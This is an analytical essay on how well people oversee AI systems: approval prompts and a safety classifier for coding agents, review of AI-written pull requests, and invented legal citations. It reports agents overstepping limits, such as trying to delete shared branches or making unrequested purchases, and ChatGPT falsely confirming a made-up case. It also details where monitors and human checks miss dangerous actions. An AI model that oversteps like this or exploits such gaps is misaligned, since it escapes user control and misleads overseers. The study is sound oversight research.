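The law students would have failed the stricter test. The assistant alone was wrong on about 7.4% of requirements, and students using it were wrong on about 6.3%. If they caught at least half of its mistakes, at most 3.7 points of their errors came from following it, and at least 2.6 points came from overruling correct recommendations. They caught more mistakes than they added, but at the same rate of overruling, an assistant that was wrong only 0.5% of the time would have been more accurate without them.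 Many workplaces limit this problem by sending a disputed output back for a second look instead of replacing it, so a false alarm takes extra time but doesn't create a new error.

### How often the machines were wrong

In all of these experiments, the machine was wrong far more often than an AI with an error rate of 0.5%.

| Task | Machine wrong on | What happened when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
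| Flight simulator with an aid | 12% of events | People noticed 59% of unannounced events and resisted 35% of wrong instructions |
| Debt cases with cited recommendations | about 7% of requirements | People caught most of the mistakes |
| Fact-checking doubtful sentences | 40% | People judged 64% correctly with quotations and 61.5% with no help |
| Agent's finished tasks | 50% | People caught 54% with either interface |
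| Questions on which the AI was unsure | 62% | People did slightly better with suggestions, perhaps by chance |
| Lie detection | 11% or 46% | No catch rate reported |

The tasks differ too much for a fair comparison, but nothing in the table suggests that the catch rate falls steadily as errors become rarer within this range. The law students had the most accurate machine and did well. How easily a person can confirm an answer may matter more than whether the machine is wrong 7% or 40% of the time.

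To find out how the rarity of errors affects human review, experimenters need to vary the machine's accuracy while keeping the task the same. Only two of the experiments described here did this. Parasuraman and colleagues compared constant with changing reliability, and found a difference only when people had other work to do. Loconte and colleagues compared detectors with 54% and 89% accuracy, and found that people followed the more accurate one more closely. That is sensible, but it implies that people will miss a larger share of a good machine's errors, though the experiment did not measure this. Neither experiment tested anything close to a fall in the error rate from 5% to 0.5%.

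At an error rate of 0.5%, such a test would need about 10,000 outputs to include 50 errors, and reviewing them at five minutes each would take more than 800 hours. Even with 50 errors, the estimated catch rate would be uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way if it were near 50%. Splitting the work among 500 people would make it manageable, but each would review only 20 outputs, and nine in ten would never see an error. They would not have time to learn from experience how rarely the AI fails. Planting extra errors would give a more precise estimate from fewer hours of reviewing, but it would also make errors common again.

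## Approval prompts for coding agents

Anthropic ran something close to such a test in 2026, when more than a thousand people each saw one dangerous request among many routine ones. The requests came from a coding agent, a program that writes software by editing files and running commands on the user's computer. Before certain actions, such as running a command that would delete a folder, the agent stops and shows an approval prompt, and the user allows or refuses the action. The user has to judge what the command would do and whether it belongs to the task they gave the agent. A colleague can still find a mistake in finished code a week later, but a command that deletes a database takes effect at once and may leave no trace in the code.

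### How often an agent asks

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally required users by default to approve every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. OpenAI's Codex interrupts less because it works in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and asks only before acting outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from inside OpenAI in which 720 of 10,000 actions would have needed a user's approval. A developer quoted in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

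Nearly all of these requests are harmless. OpenAI had a second AI agent review the 720 requests, and it approved 713. If a person takes ten seconds to read each prompt, reading all 720 takes two hours. That is about 17 minutes for each of the seven bad requests they would find, so reading the prompts is worth the time if a bad request would do more than 17 minutes' worth of damage on average. OpenAI built the reviewing agent to refuse only actions that could do serious or lasting harm, so reading the prompts looks worthwhile, provided that people notice the bad ones.

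### One dangerous command per tester

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with Claude Code in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt was changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran in either case.

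Anthropic also gave the same commands to its classifier, an AI model that blocks or allows an agent's actions. The published totals imply the following breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Willison (2026), an independent developer, accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that people stop reading prompts, but points out that the classifier would still have missed 11% of the dangerous commands. The testers blocked only 5% of the commands it missed, compared with 15% of those it caught, so using both would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

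Anthropic does not report how many safe commands the testers refused. Without that false-alarm rate, readers cannot tell whether the testers failed to recognise dangerous commands or noticed something odd and approved them anyway.

### The fall from 17% to 5%

Testers blocked the dangerous command about 17% of the time when they saw it early in a session and about 5% of the time when they saw it after 50 or more prompts. The vigilance decrement could explain this drop, but so could testers learning that the prompts are almost always safe.

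But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures describe different people. Someone who approves every prompt immediately will get through 50 prompts sooner than someone who reads each one, and may be more likely to reach that point. Suppose 60% of the early group were careful people who catch 25% of dangerous commands, and the rest were quick clickers who catch 5%. The early group would catch 17%. If only quick clickers reached 50 prompts, the late group would catch 5%, even though nobody had become less careful.

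Developers differ in how much independence they give coding agents. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of these agents about 11 kinds of work. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much independence they gave, while differences between kinds of work explained only 2.1%. Developers who gave their agents more independence also tended to approve more actions without close review.

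In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 33.6% of the 107 people who answered questions about prompts said they themselves had become less careful over time. One interviewee described getting similar requests repeatedly until "I stopped caring". These accounts cover weeks or months of use, though, not a single session.

Anthropic does not say how the vendor chose the moment for the swap. A researcher could separate the two explanations by randomly assigning each tester a prompt number for the swap beforehand and making every session long enough to reach it. Several swaps per tester would also allow comparisons within the same person, but testers might become suspicious after the first.

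The fall in the catch rate accounts for only a small part of the failure. If every tester had done as well as the early group, they would have caught about 179 of the 1,053 commands instead of 143. Breaks and shorter sessions would do little to help, because the catch rate was only 17% at the start.

### Would people do better on their own projects?

Anthropic published these results a week before it made the classifier the default for most of its plans, so it had an interest in human reviewers doing poorly. It also chose the commands and the setting. Small choices of that kind can't explain a gap as wide as 14% to 89%, but the setting may matter a good deal, because the testers had no files of their own to lose. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. A tester who approved a destructive command in a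 throwaway project might have refused it at work.

Higher stakes do not reliably make developers careful. Wu and colleagues found that 64% of their respondents often approved at least one type of action without close review. The 65 who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, did so more often than the others for six of seven types of action. Among people who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, against 43% of those who knew of none. This association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents, which could affect how many problems they hear about. Even among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% often approved actions without close review.

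People did much better in the experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Participants had no professional software background and supervised an assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of those seven.

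One likely reason for the difference is that unwanted actions made up 39% of the prompts here and perhaps one in dozens in Anthropic's study. Yan also described each action in plain language, such as "buy a lounge pass", which is easier to read than a shell command, and the whole task took a couple of minutes. A miss also means something different in the two experiments, because some participants may have wanted the lounge pass.

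### What the usage records add

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, and it suspects that many click without reading. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. High approval rates are weak evidence of carelessness. If the reviewing agent judged OpenAI's 720 requests correctly, a perfect reviewer would have approved about 99% of them. The rise from 93% to 97% could mean that users pay less attention, that the agent makes fewer bad requests, or that different people now use Claude Code.

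Refusals are an equally poor measure of safety. If one prompt in 100 is dangerous and users catch 13.6% of the dangerous ones, fewer than one in 20 refusals involve a dangerous command. Users refuse the rest for other reasons, such as finding the command pointless.

The spread of blanket permissions is more telling, because users cannot carefully review a prompt that never appears. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic estimates that 5% allow any command and another 43% have rules that are nearly as broad. A typical rule of the second kind allows any command that starts with "python", and so any Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off entirely. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI found similar rules among its own staff.

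From May to June 2026, Anthropic also looked for harm in real use by having an AI model grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that allowed such use of their data. Serious harm, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, counted only if the user had not explicitly asked for the action. Such harm appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those under the classifier.

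That comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose the classifier may have worked on different things. The percentages also don't account for how often each kind of session gets flagged. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of classifier sessions, serious harm would occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all classifier sessions, so the classifier would do worse. The classifier has the lower rate of serious harm per session unless its sessions get flagged at least 2.6 times as often as manual ones.

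### How good the replacement is

The system that replaces the prompts lets file reads and edits inside the project go ahead without checking them with the classifier. Anthropic allows this because developers can undo the edits from a record of earlier versions. The classifier judges most other actions. It sees the user's messages and the proposed action, but not the agent's explanations, so that a persuasive justification can't sway it. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the task. The user gets a prompt only if the classifier keeps blocking the agent.

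In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real sessions, compared with 11% in the later experiment. With so few cases, the true miss rate in the earlier tests could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, so the two results do not contradict each other. Anthropic had also improved the classifier before the later experiment.

The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. They therefore leave out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may do worse on those. The set also doesn't allow a fair comparison between the classifier and people, since some cases were included because a person caught them.

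In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Users know what they meant, so they should be able to judge this better than any classifier, but only if they read the approval prompt.

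The classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real ones, a rate low enough for people to leave it switched on. Anthropic wrote that for someone who carefully approves every action by hand, switching to it is "arguably a regression". In August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Users who follow that advice check the actions where a miss would do the most harm, after the classifier has removed most of their chances to practice reviewing.

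### Fewer questions about larger matters

Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39% of plans. Perhaps people check well when an agent asks them rarely and about something substantial. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) presents a model in which reviewers get tired and provide less protection when they see every action than when they see fewer.

The 39% shows that people engage with plans, but it doesn't measure how often they catch bad ones. A user may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach or have just thought of an extra requirement. Nobody knows how many of the 61% that users accept are bad.

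For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents, most of them at one large technology company. The users questioned the agent's design choices, corrected its plans and sometimes wrote the crucial lines of code themselves, but they rarely watched the agent carry out the work. Many then treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done.

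This is risky because a sound plan can contain a harmful step. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on a project), and it tried to delete branches from the shared server. A plan that said "clean up old branches" would have looked fine. Checking plans probably works best for catching misunderstood tasks, which are also what developers mostly look for. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% cited a misunderstood task or wrong direction as a reason for stepping in while the agent worked, and 34% cited a risky or destructive command.

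Yan's experiment tested more directly whether asking less often helps. For a second group of 44 people, a model approved eight harmless actions and left the other ten to the participants. Seven of those ten went beyond the user's request. Participants blocked 53.9% of the unwanted actions, no better than the 59.6% among people who decided on all 18 actions. A third group wrote standing rules in advance and saw about 11 prompts each. They mostly chose "ask me", then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about, and blocked about 40% overall.

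Eighteen prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, so these results don't rule out that fewer prompts would help a developer who would otherwise see hundreds. But they suggest that cutting the number of prompts is not enough by itself. An experiment that planted flaws in plans and varied how often people saw a plan would show whether the attention people give to plans also helps them catch errors.

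### Looking without finding

People who engage with an agent's work may still not check it in a way that could reveal a mistake. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted output without evaluating it. Most matched their effort to the stakes and the time available, much as they should under Lijo's model. One examined the agent's work at first but stopped once the agent seemed to be doing a good job. Another knew that approving things unread was a bad habit and called it "more of a discipline problem". Others noticed a problem only afterwards, for example that an AI had cited an article that did not exist.

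Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with an agent that wrote the code. In two of the six, the code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not detect. Participants knew that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code. They fixed 10 of 36 defects in the first half of the session and 18 of 35 in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done.

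In 65 of the 71 cases, reviewers made at least one check beyond the compulsory tests, but many only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code. In about half of the cases, they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, and in five of those they misread it. When they missed a defect, they usually rated their confidence at four or five out of five. A log of a reviewer's tests and questions is therefore weak evidence of a useful check, and so is the reviewer's confidence.

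An obvious failure seemed to make participants more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task whose tests had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the effect may be much smaller than it looks.

### Redesigning the check

Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers should design agents around the reviewer's limited attention. An agent could finish a logical unit of work and then present all the related changes together. It could also have firm limits on what it may do without asking, and pause before a consequential step. Batching changes keeps some of what makes plan review engaging and puts the approval request closer to the action. It would suit changes that the user can still undo, but not a permanent deletion made before the user sees the batch.

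For organisations that use agents, they propose breaks, rotation between tasks, regular work without AI, and seeded errors, with a break or retraining for reviewers who miss one. Anthropic's experiment shows that seeding errors in approval prompts can be harmless, because only the text on the screen changes. If a firm with 100 developers seeded an error in one prompt per developer each week, it would have about 430 results a month. With a catch rate near 13.6%, that would be enough to estimate the firm's overall rate to within about three percentage points. Weekly seeding would measure attention but do little to sustain it if people relax again after one correct task, as they did in Dissanayake and colleagues' small comparison.

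Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking whether reviewers spend less time while approving as much as before. They warn that this is workplace surveillance, that managers could use the data to judge performance, and that people may start changing their behavior to score well on the measure.

Another proposal is that whoever approves an action should not benefit from its approval. At present, a developer who refuses a command delays their own work. But an independent reviewer would not know what the developer had meant to permit, which the classifier already misjudges.

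Mitchell and colleagues argue that users' adaptation to search engines doesn't show they will adapt to agents, because a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions in the user's name. The adaptation to agents so far is also not reassuring, since many users have adapted by switching the approval prompts off.

Poor review could also affect future agents, because developers may use approvals to train them. Salerno and colleagues warn of a similar problem in permission systems that learn from a user's past choices, since users may keep approving requests because they are tired or facing a deadline. A system that treated every click in Anthropic's experiment as a considered judgment would have learned that 910 of the 1,053 dangerous commands were acceptable.

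## Records of how AI-written code is reviewed

A coding agent's finished code can get a second check after the developer has approved the agent's individual actions. The agent or its user submits the change as a *pull request*, a proposal to add it to the project's shared code. Other people on the project can comment, ask for changes or approve it before someone merges it. Reviewers look for defects, but reviewing also spreads knowledge of the code and lets a project control what it accepts. GitHub, which hosts many open-source projects, keeps a public record of who opened each request, who commented, what verdict they gave and when the code was merged, but not of whether anyone read the code.

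These records let researchers study far more reviews than any experiment could include. But the studies so far have not measured how many errors the code contained, so they can't be used to calculate what share of them reviewers caught.

### How much AI-written code people review

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents submitted to fairly popular GitHub projects. They found no recorded review for 61%. AI systems alone reviewed 59% of the rest, people alone reviewed 10%, and both reviewed 31%. So only 16% of all the requests had a recorded review by a person.

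The 61% depends heavily on which projects are in the sample. In projects where Duma and colleagues could compare AI-written and human-written requests, 29% of the AI-written requests and 35% of the human-written ones had no review. The published totals imply that about 74% of AI-written requests in the remaining projects had no review, so some projects evidently review very little.

In projects with both AI-written and human-written requests, the larger difference was in who reviewed them. People alone reviewed 8% of the AI-written requests that got any review, compared with 25% of the human-written ones. A person took part in about 30% of all requests of each kind. But 26% of people's comments on AI-written requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on human-written ones. Someone who gives such an instruction may have found a fault in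 the code, or may only have seen that an automatic test failed.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, followed merged code in 2,860 projects until February 2026. In mid-2025, over half of the merged AI-written pull requests had no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to between 12% and 14%, about the same as the steady rate for human-written pull requests. Over the same period, the share of projects that merged every AI-written pull request without review fell from 34% to 13%.

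Projects seem to choose which AI-written changes to leave unreviewed. They merged 69% of AI-written test changes without human review, but only 25% of AI-written bug fixes. For human-written changes, the rate was between 8% and 14% for every type. Leaving test changes unreviewed makes sense if a mistake in a test does less harm than a mistake in the product. But reviewers use tests as evidence that other code works, so a bad test that nobody reads can weaken later reviews.

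### Who counts as a reviewer

Agarwal and colleagues also recorded who took part in each review. These figures are averages across projects for the whole period:

| People who reviewed the merged request | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the developer who invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

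Independent review appears much rarer or much more common for AI-written code than for human-written code, depending on who counts as the author. If the agent is treated as a tool, the developer who invoked it is the author, and somebody else reviewed only 25.4% of AI-written requests, compared with 48.0% of human-written ones. The figure for AI-written requests rises to 65.5% if the agent is treated as the author, because that developer then counts as an independent reviewer.

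The first way of counting seems more useful for catching errors. A developer who checks an agent's code may well find mistakes, but will probably not notice if they asked for the wrong thing. Two people have usually thought through human-written code that a colleague has reviewed, but at most one has thought through AI-written code that only the agent's user has reviewed.

The averaging method also affects the figures. The table gives every project equal weight and includes the early months, when most AI-written code went unreviewed. The fall to between 12% and 14% is based on all merged requests pooled by month, so large projects count for more.

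The discrepancy between the two studies is even larger. Duma and colleagues found no trace of human review on 69% of the *human-written* requests in their comparison. Agarwal and colleagues put the equivalent share at about 14% when they pooled requests and 30.5% when they averaged projects. Duma and colleagues treated a silent approval as no review and did not limit their count to merged code, which may explain much of the gap. Because the definitions differ so much, a figure from one study can't be used as a baseline for the other.

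### Reviewers who approve more and comment less

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests between January and July 2025, and compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half. Approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% of reviews. Of the reviewers, 52% approved more often in the later half, 28% approved less often, and the rest did not change.

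The change is clearer when each person's reviews are split into tenths. Between the first and last tenth:

- approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4% of reviews;
- formal requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%;
- comments on the code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, or by 22%.

(Most of the other reviews contained comments but no verdict, so a 42.4% approval rate does not mean that reviewers turned down the majority of requests.)

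In January, people in these projects approved human-written requests more often than AI-written ones, but by June they approved AI-written ones about ten percentage points more often, so reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient towards everyone. Developers may also have started giving agents more of the easy work, which would raise approvals for AI-written code and lower them for human-written code. The size of AI-written requests hardly changed, but size is a poor measure of difficulty.

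Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for the rise in approvals. Reviewers may have learned that the code deserved more trust, growing workloads may have pushed them to approve, or they may have formed a habit of approving with less inspection. They favour habit, partly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut back most on comments. They argue that reviewers who had only come to trust the code would have inspected it as closely as before.

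That argument is weak. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who correctly believes that errors have become rarer spends less time checking. Better code also gives reviewers less to comment on, even if they read every line. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality and that approving more would be rational if the agents had improved. All the agents received updates during 2025. Yu and colleagues also found that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did. This counts somewhat against better agents as the explanation, but experience and date are hard to separate because each person's experience grows with time.

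Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, returned to the same reviewers and found that their comments had not become emptier. Comments still averaged about 18 words and were as likely as before to ask a question or request a specific change. Approvals rose gradually, with no sudden switch to rubber-stamping.

This could mean that a reviewer skips some requests and reads the others as carefully as ever, or that the reviewer reads everything and finds fewer problems. The wording of comments would give a manager little early warning. Approval rates tended to change before the specificity of comments did, and a model trained on subtler features of the text could tell a reviewer's later comments from earlier ones only a little better than chance.

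### How coverage can rise while scrutiny falls

Agarwal and colleagues describe their trend as the opposite of the one in *Habituation at the Gate*. Both can be true, because their trend concerns how many changes get any human review, while *Habituation at the Gate* concerns what a person does when reviewing.

Suppose a project's AI-written changes contain 100 errors. At first, people review half of the changes and catch 60% of the errors in them, or 30 in all. Later, they review 88% of the changes but catch only 40% of the errors in them, or about 35. The project catches more errors even though each review is less effective. The total would fall below 30 only if reviewers caught less than about 34% of the errors in the changes they reviewed.

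The two studies also cover mostly different periods, since one ends in July 2025 and the other's trend starts in May. Nobody has shown whether the 400 reviewers kept approving more after projects began reviewing more AI-written code.

New rules may explain some of the rise in coverage. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub projects. Of those policies, 74% required human involvement. A project can easily enforce such a rule by blocking merges that lack an approval, but this doesn't ensure that the reviewer reads the code carefully. If rules drove the increase, some of the new reviews may be little more than formalities.

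### What a quick approval can mean

In May 2025, the median AI-written pull request in the projects that Agarwal and colleagues studied was merged about 20 minutes after it was opened, compared with about five hours for human-written requests. GitHub's record of a 20-minute merge looks the same whether the maintainer trusted the agent with that kind of change, read the code on their own computer before the request was opened, or didn't read it at all.

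A longer wait isn't evidence of a more careful review either. In *Habituation at the Gate*, the median delay before a review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of the reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half. That delay includes the time before anyone opened the request, and Yu and colleagues think a growing backlog is the most likely cause. In Agarwal and colleagues' sample, AI-written requests took two to three hours to merge by early 2026, which could reflect more reading or longer queues.

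Studies also differ on how much discussion AI-written code receives. Half of the AI-written requests in that sample had no review comments, compared with 38% of human-written ones. But Rahman and colleagues cite a study of 278,790 review conversations by Zhong and colleagues, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code. These findings could both be true if reviewers approve many AI-written requests without comment and discuss the rest at length.

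Researchers could learn more by tracing later bug fixes back to the reviews that missed the bugs, though they would find only the errors that somebody eventually noticed. If they deliberately added errors to pull requests, they could measure what share of those errors reviewers catch. A company could do this with its own staff, as long as it removed the errors before they reached customers.

### What reviewers say they do

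Reviewers say they hold AI-written code to stricter standards. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 software practitioners in 31 countries matching questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. Most of the practitioners had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests.

| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust in the code | 52.7% | 15.5% |
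| Mainly approve once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Mainly approve once they can reason through the critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Block approval if part of the change remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Trust the author's reasoning about difficult logic | 52.6% | not asked |
| Trust the output on difficult logic if tests pass | not asked | 15.0% |

Overall, 64.9% of respondents initially trusted AI-written requests less, and 61.1% wanted more evidence before approving them. Many of those who found AI-written code harder to approve said it was often written without regard for the rest of the project or looked right when it was wrong.

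Rahman and colleagues' survey recorded developers' reported attitudes rather than observing their reviews. In Wu and colleagues' survey, most developers who said they carefully reviewed agents' code also admitted to approving agents' actions without close review. Rahman and colleagues' respondents may also have been unusually interested in the subject, since they were recruited through emails to developers and posts on LinkedIn. A person can sincerely start with little trust, as this survey found, and then relax over the next hundred reviews. Respondents who had reviewed more AI-written code reported a slightly smaller gap in trust, but the link was too weak to tell whether it was real.

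The survey also suggests that some reviewers respond to overload by turning work away. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, which uses the same survey, respondents said they would put effort into an AI-written request if it had a limited scope, came with reasons and evidence, and had a person who would answer questions and maintain the code. Otherwise they might postpone or reject it. This protects the catch rate, but it also delays or turns away good contributions that lack those signs. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of 294 projects by Afroz and colleagues, in which the share of one-time contributors' requests that projects merged was about 18% lower than it would otherwise have been.

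### Approved code that failed

Individual incidents sometimes show how review fails, though not how often. The clearest involves a software library from the internet company Cloudflare that handles OAuth, a standard way for people to let one application use their account on another without handing over a password. The library's documentation, as gregorywegory quoted it on Hacker News, described the code as largely written with Anthropic's Claude and "thoroughly reviewed by Cloudflare engineers", with particular attention to security.

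After a user grants access, an OAuth server sends the browser to a return address with a code that gives access to the account. The server must first check that the address belongs to the application the user approved, but Cloudflare's workers-oauth-provider library left out that check. According to the GitHub Advisory Database's *@cloudflare/workers-oauth-provider missing validation of redirect_uri on authorize endpoint* (2025), an attacker who lured someone to a malicious website could in some circumstances have stolen their credentials and impersonated them. Cloudflare fixed the flaw in a new version, and the advisory mentions no theft.

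The library's author wrote in the advisory that he knew about this basic requirement and had thought about it a lot while designing the library, but then "forgot to actually make sure the check was in the code". If the documentation is right about how thorough the review was, a full review missed the problem. The error was an omission, so there was no faulty line for a reviewer to notice. The library contained a similar, less important check at a later step, which may have made the gap harder to see. More knowledge would not have helped, but a written list of required checks might have.

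In a smaller incident, involving the Linux operating system, the review looks more like a short check. Corbet (2025), in *Supporting kernel development with large language models*, reports that the developer Sasha Levin submitted a change that a language model had written entirely, including its description. Levin reviewed and tested the change, and it went into Linux 6.15. It also removed a marker for data that the system reads often but rarely alters, which the description didn't mention.

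In *ReviewGPT*, a comment on the article, the maintainer who accepted the change wrote that he missed the removal because he thought Levin had written the code, and Levin would not have dropped the marker without saying so (nevets, 2025). The consequences were slight, because the marker affected only speed, in a part of the system where speed was not critical. But reviewers commonly rely on what they know of the author. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 77.9% said that an author's track record influenced how much they trusted human-written code. A track record is useful evidence only if the reviewer knows which person or AI tool wrote the code.

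The cryptocurrency lending platform Moonwell suffered a much costlier failure in February 2026. A faulty change made its software value a token worth about $2,200 at little more than a dollar, and traders quickly exploited the mistake. Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* reports that the platform was left with $1.8 million in bad debt and that the change listed Claude Opus 4.6 as a co-author. Rekt's *Moonwell* reports that the change had passed an AI review by GitHub's Copilot, a human review and a vote of the platform's token holders.

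Those accounts don't establish how closely the human reviewer read the change, so the reviewer may have skimmed it or read it carefully and missed the error. They also leave some doubt about whether the AI wrote the faulty part. A security auditor who first blamed Claude later said that senior developers could have made the same mistake, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*.

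### AI reviewers that look first

AI systems already do much of the initial review. In Duma and colleagues' data, they wrote 72% of the review comments on AI-written requests and were the only recorded reviewers for 53% of the *human-written* requests that got a review.

In March 2026 Andrew Morton, who maintains Linux's memory management code, proposed that anyone submitting a change to that code should have to respond to feedback from Sashiko, an AI reviewer. Other maintainers objected, and LWN's *The role of LLMs in patch review* describes a wider argument over how and when to adopt Sashiko.

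Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, argue that AI reviewers should not replace people. Among AI-written pull requests whose reviews contained comments but no verdict, projects merged 45.2% of the 281 that only AI reviewed and 68.4% of the 1,176 that only people reviewed. In 60% of the 98 AI-reviewed requests that projects closed without merging, at most 30% of the AI's comments raised a significant problem, such as a crash or a security flaw.

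The merge rates don't show that AI reviewers did a worse job. Maintainers may ignore the requests they find least promising, leaving only an AI to review them, or the AI may have found real faults that justified closing a request. Chowdhury and colleagues also didn't measure how many useless comments appeared on merged requests, so they can't show that such comments caused projects to abandon the others. Still, people have a reason to stop reading a reviewer whose comments are often wrong or trivial. Chowdhury and colleagues cite an analysis in which developers acted on 60% of comments from humans, but 0.9% to 19.2% of comments from AI reviewers.

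These records are from 2025, and AI reviewers have since improved. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) describes a bug that made Claude Code discard its earlier reasoning at every turn, which made it forgetful and repetitive. The faulty change had passed several human and automated reviews and several kinds of test. Anthropic doesn't say whether AI wrote it. When Anthropic later gave two of its models the change and the related code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and the older Opus 4.6 did not. This is only one bug, and Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms either model raised. But the case suggests that a reviewer's access to the surrounding code matters, since Anthropic responded by giving its AI reviewer more of it.

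When an AI reviews outputs before people do, people see errors less often. In the example firm, 10,000 outputs a month contain 500 errors, and human reviewers miss 100 of them. If an AI reviewer first removes 80% of the errors, people see an error in about one output in 100 instead of one in 20. Even if that rarity cuts their catch rate from 80% to 30%, only 70 errors get through. But if the AI reviewer removes only 60%, and people's catch rate still falls to 30% because they believe it has already done the checking, 140 get through, more than with no AI reviewer.

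The risk is greater when the same company's models write and review the code, because they may miss the same errors. The remaining errors are then the ones AI is worst at detecting. If people also find them hard to detect, even the 30% in this example could be optimistic.

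## Invented citations in court filings

Language models sometimes invent the earlier decisions that lawyers cite to support their arguments, or misreport what real ones say. Invented material has reached courts and tribunals in more than 2,000 known cases, even though it should be easy to catch. Looking up a case takes a minute or two, and in US courts the lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for its accuracy, whoever or whatever drafted it. Filings also get a check that few pull requests do, because the opposing lawyers want to find fault with them. If the signer misses an invented case, those lawyers may well find it, and if they don't, the judge might.

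### Mata v. Avianca

The first famous case was an injury claim against the airline Avianca. A New York lawyer used ChatGPT for research, and six of the decisions cited in the resulting brief did not exist. The lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and it answered yes. A colleague signed the brief without reading the cases. Avianca's lawyers could not find the six decisions and told the court. According to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty in June 2023 and found bad faith, citing "acts of conscious avoidance" and misleading statements to the court.

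Nobody on that side made the one check that would have exposed the error. The first lawyer asked the system that had made the mistake, much like the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study who asked an agent to check its own code, and the second lawyer relied on the first. Willison (2025) had hoped the publicity would deter other lawyers from doing the same, but two years later there were 116 known cases.

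### What the database counts

That total comes from a public database that Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started in April 2025. It lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, plus a few in which the use of AI remained unproven. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. The database listed 2,184 by 12 October 2026, and *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported the newest count, 2,334, on 23 November.

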